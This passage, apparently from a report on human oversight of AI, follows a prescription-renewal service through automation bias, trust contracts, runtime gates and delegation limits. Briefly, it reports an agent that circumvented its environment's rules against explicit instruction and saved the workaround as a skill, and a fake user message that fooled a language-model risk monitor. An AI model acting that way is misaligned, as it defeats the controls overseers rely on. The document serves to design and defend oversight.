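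Displaying confidence is meant to direct attention to the doubtful cases. If the scores are calibrated, a pharmacist who sees "75%" knows that one such recommendation in four is wrong and that it is worth checking carefully. But a high score discourages her from checking, so she is more likely to miss the errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one screen displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. Participants did no better with this screen than with an explanation alone.

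### Warning people about errors

A warning is the easiest measure to add, since it takes one sentence. Vicente and Matute tested warnings on 175 university students who played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each student looked at pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. A label above each picture gave an AI's recommendation, which was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells.

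Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The table converts the reported error rates into mistakes per student.

| What students read | Mistakes on the 10 pictures with wrong advice | Mistakes on the 50 with correct advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| "80% correct" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
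| No figure | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The warning cut mistakes after wrong advice by more than half and did no detectable harm when the advice was right. But suspicious students could confirm good advice at a glance by comparing two colours. Suspicion would do more harm in a task where checking is hard.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Warned students did clearly better than uninformed ones only in the second half of the wrong-advice pictures, because the uninformed students followed the AI more and more as the task went on. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Students who were given no figure for the AI's error rate estimated it most accurately, at 22% against a true rate of 17%, but this did not stop them from following its wrong advice most often.

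Two further experiments tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 online participants, when the AI's advice was wrong, the warning lowered the error rate from about 30% to 17%. Among 243 others, the rate fell only from 35% to 32%, a drop that could be chance, and people working without the AI made mistakes on just 4% of the same pictures.

When the researchers then switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made the mistake it tended to make 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never seen the AI's advice. A warning may therefore do more to stop reviewers from learning a system's errors than to stop them from accepting a particular recommendation.

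Warnings can also cause unwarranted distrust. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model. A specific warning seems safer than a general one. A pharmacist warned that "this system often misreads kidney results from the northern hospital" knows which results to check and has been given no reason to doubt the others.

### A traffic light for physicians

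In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined a warning with displayed confidence. A nudge is a cue that influences a choice without restricting it. They randomised 72 physicians who had already been trained to use language models. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

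Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw two cues, which the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences describes in detail. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a coloured light for the particular case. Three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

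- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident, and a standard safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

Reviewers scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real, but it could be small.

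The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with correct advice, so they combine the effect of catching errors with the effect of refusing good advice. If the nudge had no effect on the cases with correct advice, it raised scores on those with wrong advice by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the wrong half and a loss of five on the correct half would give nearly the same average. In the renewal service, where 3.85% of recommendations are wrong, a nudge that produced this gain and loss would lower the average score by about four points.

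It is also unclear how much the nudge changed the physicians' thinking, because the light gave them new information from two other companies' models, which had examined the recommendation. A service could use disagreement between models to decide which cases to escalate. But if all three models share a blind spot, the light will be green or orange on the errors that a person most needs to catch.

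### Planted cases, second readers and accountability

Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. This makes targets less rare and gives the screener feedback that ordinary work seldom provides. Planted cases can also be used to measure the catch rate, but the question here is whether they raise it.

Research on rare targets suggests that planted cases would help people catch more errors. But if rarity makes people stricter about what they report, planted cases should make them more willing to report, which would also raise the false correction rate. In the signal detection model used earlier, a pharmacist who goes from changing 1% of correct recommendations to changing 3% would raise her catch rate from 60% to about 76%. On the day's 300 requests, she would catch 5.5 more errors but introduce 5.3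 new ones.

This trade-off is worthwhile at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag and a miss could mean a bomb on an aeroplane. It isn't worthwhile for most renewals, but it could be for methotrexate, where a wrong renewal does far more harm than a day's delay.

A second reader raises the catch rate without asking anyone to be more suspicious. If two pharmacists each catch 60% of errors independently, and either can change the order, together they catch 84%. They also wrongly change about 2% of correct recommendations, compared with 1% for one pharmacist.

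| Band | Extra reviews | Further net reduction in errors | Cost of the extra reviews, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 200 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 75% confidence | 100 | 5.3 | 2 |

A second reader is therefore worth paying for only in the lowest band. Even there, the calculation overstates the benefit, because two pharmacists who have the same training and look at the same screen will tend to miss the same errors. The calculation is invalid if the second pharmacist can see that the first has approved. Second readings in Swedish breast screening also find few extra cancers.

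Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy gives them a reason to put effort into checking, but the effect depends largely on what managers measure. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow advice against their own judgement because they expect to be held responsible for any error they make by rejecting it. The mock jurors described earlier gave doctors reason for that fear. Penda Health's comparisons between colleagues held clinicians accountable for responding to red alerts rather than for being right.

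To reward accuracy, the renewal service would have an expert re-check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations and report both kinds of mistake to the pharmacist. Judging her on one week's results would mostly reward luck. A pharmacist who reviews 60 requests a day encounters about 35 errors in a working week, so a measured catch rate of 60% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 75%.

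### What the reviewer needs on the screen

The review screen should show the source evidence before the recommendation, or at least beside it. The child-welfare workers who made allowances for faulty scores could see the families' records. A pharmacist likewise needs to be able to compare the system's summary with the laboratory's figures, units and dates without opening another program.

The screen should also list what the system did not consider, to help prevent errors of omission. For a renewal, this might be a hospital letter that arrived yesterday, medicines bought without a prescription and anything the patient wrote in the comment box. Ordinary software should produce the list by comparing the record with the inputs the system used, because a language model asked to name its own omissions could leave out the same things again.

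The review should give a specific reason for the escalation. "The last two potassium results disagree" helps the pharmacist decide where to start, unlike "Confidence 75%." Because a specific reason may lead her to check only the potassium, it belongs below the evidence.

The wording of the advice matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) had people read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and sending the police, whom they were told to call only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion between participants to detect bias. People were more likely to decide without bias when the biased AI described the situation than when it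 prescribed an action. The pharmacist has to draw her own conclusion from "Kidney function has fallen by 20% since April", but she can simply accept "refuse renewal".

In studies with airline pilots, Zhang looked at diversions, when a crew has to choose another airport. He concluded that AI should support the steps that lead up to the choice and introduce a recommendation only towards the end. His experiments with lay users also found that over-reliance grew with repeated use, so a screen built around a ready answer becomes riskier the longer people use it.

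Finally, disagreeing must take no more effort than agreeing. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a form and a six-minute telephone call, a tired pharmacist has a reason to approve that has nothing to do with the patient. Three changes would even this out:

- No answer is selected in advance, and "renew", "change" and "refuse" are buttons of equal size.
- Every answer requires the same short entry, such as the date of the test the pharmacist relied on.
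- After a refusal, the software drafts the message to the patient's doctor and a colleague makes the call.

The entry adds a few seconds to each approval. If pharmacists change 24 recommendations a day, the colleague spends about two and a half hours on calls. The service pays for that time under any design, but with this one the pharmacist can refuse without falling behind on her other requests.

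### Reviewing the premises

Some recommendations are too complex to check as a whole. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes that experts review the premises a recommendation depends on. The proposal is meant for decisions where people disagree about the goal, results arrive late and mistakes are hard to reverse. Whether to stop chemotherapy is one example.

In Jain's design, the software keeps a list of premises outside the language model and marks each as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard the expert has set. The software blocks an action until every premise it depends on is committed, unless the expert overrides the block and accepts a logged risk.

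The expert sees a "decision slice" instead of the whole list. It contains the premises that could change the decision, the evidence against them, what would follow if one were false, and one or two ways to check whether it is. For the chemotherapy decision, a slice might show the premise "the patient would accept three months of sickness for a modest chance of a longer life", marked as contested because a nurse's note contradicts it. The expert can check this premise by asking the patient.

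The next step depends on the type of premise in dispute. The team reconsiders the goals if people disagree about them, runs a test if they disagree about cause and effect, and negotiates the standard if they disagree about how much evidence is enough. Jain gives the example of a teacher whose pupil scores 85% on physics drills but cannot explain the physics. The premise to test before the pupil moves on is that high drill scores show understanding.

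The proposal is untested, but Jain makes predictions that a trial could check, including faster decisions of equal quality and fewer wrong acceptances and overrides. Related evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which splitting a data analysis into editable goals and assumptions helped users verify it, but the assumptions exercise in Ghosh and colleagues' study had no clear advantage over no exercise.

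Two problems seem likely in practice. An expert can contest only the premises on the list, many of which the language model proposes. She may also come to approve premises as automatically as other people approve recommendations. But a single premise is often much easier to check than a finished plan, and explanations were useful because they made checking easier.

### People who oversee AI agents

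An AI agent carries out a series of actions, so its overseer has to judge what it did as well as what it produced. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents, most of them at least several times a week. To oversee an agent, the developers set limits before giving it an instruction, worked out a plan with it, watched it as it ran, and reviewed the result.

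The review was often the hard part because the developers had not written the code and found it difficult to follow. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and all were keen users, so less experienced people may well do worse.

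The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows the danger of relying on tests. The hidden defects passed the automatic checks, and many of the 36 programmers missed them but felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it.

In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users described long exchanges in which they did little more than approve commands or ask the agent to fix whatever had failed. One stayed inattentive until an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". A log's count of prompts, clicks or approvals is therefore poor evidence that anyone evaluated the work.

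Suppose the renewal service replaced its system with an agent that can order blood tests, write to doctors and amend records. A pharmacist asked to approve each action would approve hundreds a day with little thought. Limits set in advance do not depend on her attention. For example, the service could let the agent read any record and order tests, but not amend records or cancel tests. Someone other than the agent should choose the checks for the final result, before seeing the agent's work. A pharmacist who has already decided that a safe renewal needs a kidney test from the past year will look for the test, even when the agent's report is fluent and every automatic check has passed.

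## Writing the arrangement down as a trust contract

The renewal service's managers have decided who has authority, which requests go to a pharmacist and what she sees when she opens one. Most of these decisions exist only in software settings, staff rotas and people's memories, so an update or a new manager could change one without anyone noticing. A trust contract collects the decisions and the evidence for them in one document.

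### Trusted to do what?

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, even if nobody has written it down. By its definition, a person trusts a system when she believes it will uphold a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't.

The researcher Robert Hoffman has said he is sure his word processor will handle a simple document and equally sure it will crash on a long one. Whether he trusts it depends on the document, so "Do you trust it?" is a less useful question than one that names the task and the conditions. Similarly, a pharmacist might trust the renewal system to repeat a blood-pressure tablet for a patient with a recent kidney test, but not to decide whether another patient should restart the tablet after a hospital stay.

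Naming the conditions can make even a weak system useful. Suppose a system is right on 95% of simple requests and 5% of complicated ones, and the two kinds are equally common. It is right only half the time overall, but users could rely on it under a contract limited to simple requests.

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if it is caused by the system's actual ability to keep the contract. If a pharmacist trusts the system because its screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted, even if the system is good. The researchers suggest measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The heart-sound study described earlier did something similar. Average trust fell only slightly as the AI's accuracy dropped to zero, so the AI's ability seems to have caused little of the trust, though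 people may need longer to notice a decline.

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same idea as a probability. A person's trust is appropriate when the probability she assigns to the system keeping a contract matches the actual probability. A pharmacist who expects 99% of renewals in the 95% band to be right trusts the system too much there, and she may trust it too little elsewhere. Her answer to a single survey question about trust would average the two mistakes.

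### Evidence that a system can keep its contract

A trust contract needs supporting evidence. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the system will behave. He suggests grading each certificate from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, whether it is relevant to the contract, and whether people can understand it. Many certificates fail because their conclusions are too broad.

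| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 2,000 past renewals at the northern hospital | A low error rate for similar patients there | A low error rate at the southern hospital |
| A mathematical proof that the software cannot order more than the listed maximum dose | No order above that maximum | The dose being right for the patient |
| A high score on a medical licensing exam | Broad medical knowledge | Accurate reading of the service's own records |

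The first row describes a mistake that Shen says was common with early medical AI. Developers tested a model on one hospital's data and concluded that it would work at another.

Tests can target a single clause of a contract. To support the clause "the system is as accurate for patients over 75 as for younger ones", the service would need many requests from both groups, even if few older patients use it. Jacovi and colleagues list the requirements for any such test to count. The cases must be representative and correctly labelled, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and passing must mean that the system can keep the contract. The last requirement is difficult to meet for fairness, because there are several reasonable measures and no system can satisfy all of them, so the contract has to name the measure.

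A language model can answer the same request differently on different runs, so *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) counts a test case as passed only if every one of several repeated runs succeeds. A system that gets a case right 95% of the time would pass all of eight runs only about 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). Song would require a perfect record on safety rules but accept a 95% pass rate on cases that test ordinary quality.

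Opinions differ on whether anyone also needs to understand how the system works inside. Shen argues that being able to run a system on any input is enough to judge it, and usually necessary. Jacovi and colleagues think explanations can also warrant trust, if the user understands the system's reasoning and it matches what she would expect of good reasoning. For the renewal service, tests on its own requests are stronger evidence, but looking inside can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Shen himself describes an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, and anyone who knows this can predict that it will fail on a spoon without sauce.

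### Advance directives for military systems

Some systems act when nobody can intervene. A missile-defence system may have only seconds to respond, and an underwater drone may spend weeks out of contact. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an advance control directive. The idea comes from the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide.

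Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that people could follow what they do. The directive would then record, among other things, the conditions in which the system may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, the safety procedures, who is responsible for what, and what the system must log.

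Devitt holds that a commander can be responsible for actions she does not supervise, as long as she was free to refuse, knew the relevant facts and understood the system. A patient's directive is likewise weaker if doctors misinformed her. A commander who signs after a ten-minute briefing would not meet this standard.

Such a process might have helped with the Patriot missile batteries described earlier, because somebody would have had to approve their overly broad criteria, and a simulation with friendly aircraft might have exposed the problem. But nobody has tested the proposal, and Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course the patient imagined. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to functions people can plan for. A machine also will not reconsider the agreement.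 That makes it predictable, but it may keep following the agreement when it no longer fits the situation, whereas a doctor can notice this about a directive.

### The Runtime Assurance Contract

A directive fixes permissions before a task starts. A service that handles requests all day also needs rules for changing the system's permissions as new information arrives. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a six-part Runtime Assurance Contract for this purpose.

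| Part | What it settles | Example in the renewal service |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary | Whether an action is allowed, needs review or is forbidden | Repeating a dose is allowed, changing one needs review, and starting a new drug is forbidden |
| Component eligibility | Whether a particular model or tool may do this task | A model tested only on adults may not handle a child's request |
| Transition policy | What happens next | After a failed laboratory lookup, the system tries twice more and then escalates |
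| Human authority and capacity | Who may decide, how quickly, and how many cases they can take | The duty pharmacist decides up to 60 requests a day |
| Evidence record | What the system logs at every step | The blood results used, the software version and the pharmacist's decision |
| Hard gates | Conditions that must hold before the system acts | The kidney test is less than a year old |

The transition policy chooses among eight steps: run a component, verify information, retry, switch to another component, escalate, wait, act or stop. Each request has a limited number of retries, so the system cannot keep retrying until the request passes.

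Zabolotnii lists six gates as a minimum. The action must lie within the boundary or have approval, the information must be fresh and traceable, the record must be complete, and the component must be eligible. If the action needs review, a qualified person must be able to respond in time. Any earlier failure must have been resolved.

The permission rule is short. The system may act only if the transition policy has chosen "act" and every applicable gate passes:

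permission = (next step is "act") and (gate 1 passes) and … and (gate *n* passes)

A gate blocks the action if it fails or its result is unknown. Managers can leave out a gate that does not apply, but they must record why.

Unknown results need care because software can easily present them as reassuring ones. If a search for a patient's allergies times out, a badly written program may show "no allergies". Song separates four outcomes of a lookup: it found a value, worked but found nothing, failed, or returned something out of date. A search that worked but found nothing shows that the patient has no allergies only if the source would normally record them. A hospital database that covers only inpatients would not record the allergies of a patient who was never admitted.

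Suppose a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets. The laboratory's computer does not respond, so the result of the kidney gate is unknown. The system tries twice more, then escalates the request to the duty pharmacist, who telephones the laboratory, enters the test result and approves the renewal. Before the order is sent, a hospital letter arrives that adds a new drug to the patient's record. The pharmacist's approval covered the old record, so it lapses, and she has to review the request again.

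If the record had stayed the same, her approval would have remained valid after she went home. The managers still have to define which changes to the record cancel an approval. If a new telephone number did, pharmacists would spend much of the day approving the same requests twice.

Zabolotnii derives five rules that should hold whatever else the contract contains:

- An AI model cannot authorise a consequential action or widen its own limits.
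- A failed or unknown gate blocks the action.
- Low confidence can reduce what the system may do, but high confidence cannot excuse it from a check.
- If a required review cannot happen in time, the system waits or stops, and silence never counts as approval.
- A missing record is a failure to deal with immediately, not paperwork to complete later.

A reported incident shows why the first rule matters. The developers of an open-source agent system found that their agent had discovered a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent then saved the method as a reusable skill, which later updates improved. Zabolotnii does not claim that his gates would have prevented this.

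The fourth rule excludes a one-hour veto wherever the contract requires a review. It still allows the service to send a week's tablets when a deadline passes, if the contract treats this as a smaller action with its own gates and the full request stays in the queue.

### Why a weighted score can let a failure through

Many systems combine several warning signs into one risk score and refuse an action when the score reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii cites an example from a software vendor's documentation that uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a refusal threshold of 0.6. Suppose the renewal service used these numbers for a dose above the maximum (0.45), a dangerous interaction (0.30) and an outdated kidney test (0.25).

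| Warning signs present | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated test | 0.25 | Goes out |
| Interaction | 0.30 | Goes out |
| Excessive dose | 0.45 | Goes out |
| Interaction and outdated test | 0.55 | Goes out |
| Excessive dose and outdated test | 0.70 | Refused |
| Excessive dose and interaction | 0.75 | Refused |
| All three | 1.00 | Refused |

An excessive dose goes out if nothing else is wrong, because the two satisfied conditions make up for the failed one. In the vendor's message-screening example, a message with an 85% chance of requesting someone's password scores only 0.38 if it shows no other warning sign. The same vendor's more detailed guide gives each hazard its own threshold, so software developers know of the problem.

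The score makes the same decisions as a set of gates only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Zabolotnii proves this for signs that are either present or absent, when both methods use the same detectors and each sign sometimes appears alone. At a threshold of 0.25 or below, any single sign is enough for a refusal, as with gates. Above 0.25, an outdated kidney test alone is not enough. A score can therefore be as strict as gates, but only if its designer prevents good results from offsetting bad ones.

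Overall averages can hide failures in the same way. Song describes an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% while adding a 4% failure rate on a rule such as keeping personal data private. A manager who sees only the average would approve it.

Scores have an advantage over separate gates when each sign is weak. A slight fall in kidney function, a recent illness and a new medicine may each be unremarkable, but together they may justify a call to the patient. Separate gates would miss the combination unless someone wrote a gate for it. Zabolotnii allows a score to route requests, for example by sending a high total to a pharmacist, as long as a low total cannot waive a gate.

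Gates also stop some sound requests. If each of six gates wrongly stopped 1% of sound requests, independently of the others, together they would stop about 5.9% (1 − 0.99^6). For the 700 requests a day in the top confidence band, that means about 41 extra reviews, which would take a pharmacist more than three hours. The managers should reserve hard gates for conditions serious enough to justify the extra reviews.

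### Testing the gates

Zabolotnii tested the idea on an AI coding agent, where the risky action is changing a file. He compared the gates with the vendor's example score and with a score whose weights and threshold he chose after seeing the results. The first test set had 174 invented cases, half harmful changes and half harmless. The correct response was to block 63 of the 87 harmful changes and send the other 24 to a person. OpenAI's Codex, a coding system, then wrote a second set without seeing the gates or the earlier cases.

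| Outcome | Gates | Example score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through, of 63 it should have blocked | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Let through, of 24 that needed review | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrongly refused, of 87 harmless changes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Let through, of 79 harmful changes in the second set | 35 | 78 | 35 |

The example score failed badly, but the tuned score did exactly as well as the gates. The zeros in the second row also overstate how well the gates and the tuned score work. In the first run, each let through seven of those 24 cases, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors that both use.

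The second set is a fairer test, and the gates let through 35 of its 79 harmful changes. Two of these came from a fault in the test setup, 11 contained obviously fake passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, and six were of a kind that the detectors were never meant to catch. That leaves 16 real misses among 62 cases, or about 26%. No detector flagged anything in those 16, so neither method had a warning to act on. Similarly, the renewal service's gate for dangerous interactions can catch only the interactions on its list.

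Two smaller tests examined the rest of the contract. In 18 scripted sequences of events, the full contract chose the specified next step every time. A version that checked only the current gates got 12 right, one that kept approvals valid after the facts changed got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. The results show which mistakes each part prevents, but Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the answers.

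The last test compared the full contract with a separately written program that followed the same policy for approving changes to shared code. Both matched two AI judges' labels for all 72 attempted actions. The contract therefore showed no advantage over ordinary software that applies the same rules carefully.

All of these cases are synthetic, and none comes from medicine. They give little reason to think that gates catch more problems than a well-set score. The better argument for gates is that they have no weights to get wrong and a refusal shows which condition failed. A pharmacist can act on "kidney test 14 months old" much more easily than on "risk 0.62".

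A score can also be easier to manipulate. Zabolotnii cites a research system that paused an agent's action whenever a language model rated its risk at 3 out of 10 or higher. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts were rated below the threshold. A gate checked by a language model would have the same weakness, so ordinary software should check the gates wherever possible.

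### Terms for delegating authority

Contracts also need terms for how long authority lasts and whether the system can pass it on. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as a contractual relationship and distinguishes several kinds, which can be combined.

| Kind of delegation | Example in the renewal service |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do anything the pharmacist may do |
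| Scoped | It may read blood results but not psychiatric notes |
| Conditional | It may order a blood test only if the last one is over a year old |
| Time-limited | It may reschedule appointments until 6 p.m. today |
| Limited in depth | It may pass a task to one other agent, which may not pass it on |
| Several approvers | It may contact 500 patients at once only if two managers agree |

Full delegation is the easiest to set up, but it is the hardest to defend because one misunderstanding exposes everything the pharmacist can access. Under the proposed rules, an agent can open a file only if it is working in the right area and its authority traces back to a person who may open that file. In one example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for an hour, after which the agent automatically loses access.

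*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a limit on amount. Its example is an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two stated times, with a named person as its accountable owner. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on time and computing resources, but does not cover when a person must approve, which it leaves to future work. Approval is the central question for high-stakes decisions, so a service could not adopt such a contract unchanged.

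Requiring several approvers can protect less than it seems to. Suppose each manager independently notices 60% of bad proposals and approves the other 40%. If two managers must both approve, 16% of bad proposals get through. If approval from any two of three managers is enough, 35% get through, which is barely better than the 40% with one manager alone. The "two of three" rule keeps work moving when somebody is on holiday, but it lets two people outvote the one who noticed the problem. A contract that uses it should state that one objection stops the action.

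Tomašev and colleagues point out that when agents pass tasks along a chain, each may carry out any request that breaks no obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents before it is questioned. Song requires that an agent never give another agent more authority than it has itself. Agents must also keep facts separate from guesses when they pass information on, so that "the patient may have stopped taking the tablets" does not become "the patient has stopped" two steps later.

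Some contracts also state what the system needs from its surroundings. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit. This requirement applies only when the assumption holds, so the contract needs another clause for when the information is missing, such as "make no refunds".

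### A contract for the renewal service

The draft below combines these terms. It covers one decision because Song advises a separate contract whenever the evidence, limits of authority or accountable person differ. A system that also adjusted doses would need a second contract.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The system may renew an existing prescription for an adult, at the same dose, for up to three months, if the drug is on List A. It may not start, stop or change a drug. Methotrexate always goes to a pharmacist. |
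| 2. Version and data | These terms apply to version 4.2 of the system and to records from the six listed hospitals. |
| 3. Evidence | An independent check of 2,000 renewals above 95.1% confidence found 10 errors. Pharmacists caught 60% of the system's errors and wrongly changed 1% of its correct recommendations. |
| 4. Hard gates | The patient's identity matches the record. The dose is within the legal and clinical maximum. Any required blood test is in date and plausible. The record shows no listed interaction. Every lookup succeeded. The patient has not asked for a pharmacist. |
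| 5. Thresholds | If every gate passes, the system may renew above 95.1% confidence. Below 90%, or if a gate fails, a pharmacist decides. Between 90% and 95.1%, a pharmacist decides if time allows, and up to 60 requests a day may otherwise go out marked "not reviewed". Any others wait. |
| 6. Named roles | The chief pharmacist owns this contract and can suspend the system at any time. Duty pharmacists may renew, change or refuse. Five are on duty each day, with at most 60 reviews each. |
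| 7. Deadline | A pharmacist decides at least one day before the tablets run out. After that, the request goes to the on-call pharmacist. |
| 8. Fallback | If nobody has decided when the tablets run out, the service sends one week's supply of drugs on List B, provided that every gate passes. Otherwise it holds the order and a pharmacist telephones the patient that day. |
| 9. Records | For each request, the service keeps the data used, the result of each gate, the confidence, the software version, and who decided, when and why. It keeps these for two years. |
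| 10. Patients | Patients learn that an AI system may handle their request. They can ask for a pharmacist, an explanation or a second decision. |
| 11. Changes and expiry | The contract expires after six months, or at once if the system's version changes. Records from a hospital that changes its reporting go to a pharmacist until someone has tested them. Only the chief pharmacist can renew or amend these terms, after seeing new evidence. |

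The evidence in clause 3, ten errors in 2,000, suggests an error rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%. At 0.9%, the system would send out about six wrong renewals a day in its top band, compared with the 3.5 the managers expect. The clause should therefore state the sample size as well as the percentage.

Clause 5 lets up to 60 requests in the middle confidence band skip review, but any request that fails a gate must be reviewed. The managers made review of the middle band optional because the earlier calculations showed that it is barely worthwhile. Without the limit, they could respond to every staff shortage by letting more requests skip review.

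Clause 8 will sometimes leave a patient without tablets, because a failed gate blocks the week's supply too. If a laboratory's computers were down for several days, this could happen to many patients at once. For certain drugs, the chief pharmacist could allow a week's supply even when the kidney result is unavailable, but she should decide this beforehand, drug by drug, and write it into List B.

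Clause 11 prevents anyone from quietly lowering the standard to suit the system. Song makes this an absolute rule for self-improving software, which may propose a change but may not alter the criteria for accepting it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further, proposing that the owner cryptographically sign each version of the policy and that the system's decisions have signed receipts. Signing doesn't improve a bad clause, but it makes tampering easier to detect.

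### Objections to contracts

The first objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, illustrate this with a hiker who reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The system fulfilled its contract to find the shorter path, but she needed help with a different question, such as whether to wait or turn back.

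Some argue that matching trust to a system's reliability makes sense only when people already know the goals, the options and what counts as a correct answer. Renewing a prescription mostly meets these conditions, but deciding whether to stop chemotherapy does not. A contract for the chemotherapy decision could still cover parts of the work, such as collecting every scan and quoting survival figures accurately, but it should not guarantee the right choice.

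For routine work, a contract can handle surprises by sending any case outside its terms to a person. This works only if the software recognises those cases. In Zabolotnii's test, the detectors missed 16 of the 62 harmful changes they were meant to catch. Zabolotnii also warns that rules that block action by default can delay care and deny people services, though he did not measure how often they would. In war, a plan that is too detailed can cause problems even when people carry it out. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a plan with fixed phases nearly led to a British disaster.

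Another objection is that trust between people involves more than keeping to terms. A good pharmacist who notices that a patient sounds confused on the phone will do something about it, even though no contract required her to listen for that. People also expect goodwill from one another and feel betrayed when it is missing. Jacovi and colleagues agree that their definition does not capture all of this. They mean it for AI systems, which have no real intentions of their own, and they regard trust in a system's developer as trust between people.

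Shen likewise separates trust in the tool from trust in whoever uses it. A patient might accept that the renewal system is accurate but suspect that the company running it favours expensive brands. More accuracy tests would not resolve that suspicion. She would need to know who pays the company and who can inspect its decisions. The contract can require some of this information to be disclosed, but she still has to decide whether she believes the people who signed it.

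The most serious objection is that people can rely on the document instead of doing the oversight it describes. Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies to trust contracts, since a signed contract with a named pharmacist may reassure everyone while she approves requests without reading them. She is also easy to blame if something goes wrong, because clause 6 names her.

Song tries to prevent this by giving every rule a number and linking it to at least one realistic situation and one automatic test. Software then flags any rule without a test, and staff check the system's actual behavior against the rules. The method should help with rules such as "no dose above the maximum", but Song offers only constructed examples and no controlled trial. An automatic test also cannot show whether a pharmacist thought about a request before approving it, so clause 3 includes the pharmacists'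 measured catch rate as well as the system's accuracy.

Staffing is easier to enforce, because the contract can make a shortage visible. Zabolotnii counts a named reviewer as oversight only if she has time to respond, and he calls this a minimum condition. Suppose the managers cut the team from five pharmacists to three, which leaves 180 reviews a day. The 100 requests in the lowest band and the 41 stopped by false alarms from the gates would take up 141 of those reviews. The pharmacists could then review 39 of the 200 requests in the middle band, and another 60 could go out unreviewed. That would leave about 100 patients a day waiting, and the managers would have to restore the staff, narrow the service or ask the chief pharmacist to sign a weaker contract.

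## Testing, widening and withdrawing the system's authority

The renewal service's contract expires after six months, and the chief pharmacist may renew or amend it only after seeing new evidence. She could then let the system handle more drugs or fewer. Staged authority means widening or narrowing, step by step, what a system may do without review, as evidence about it accumulates.

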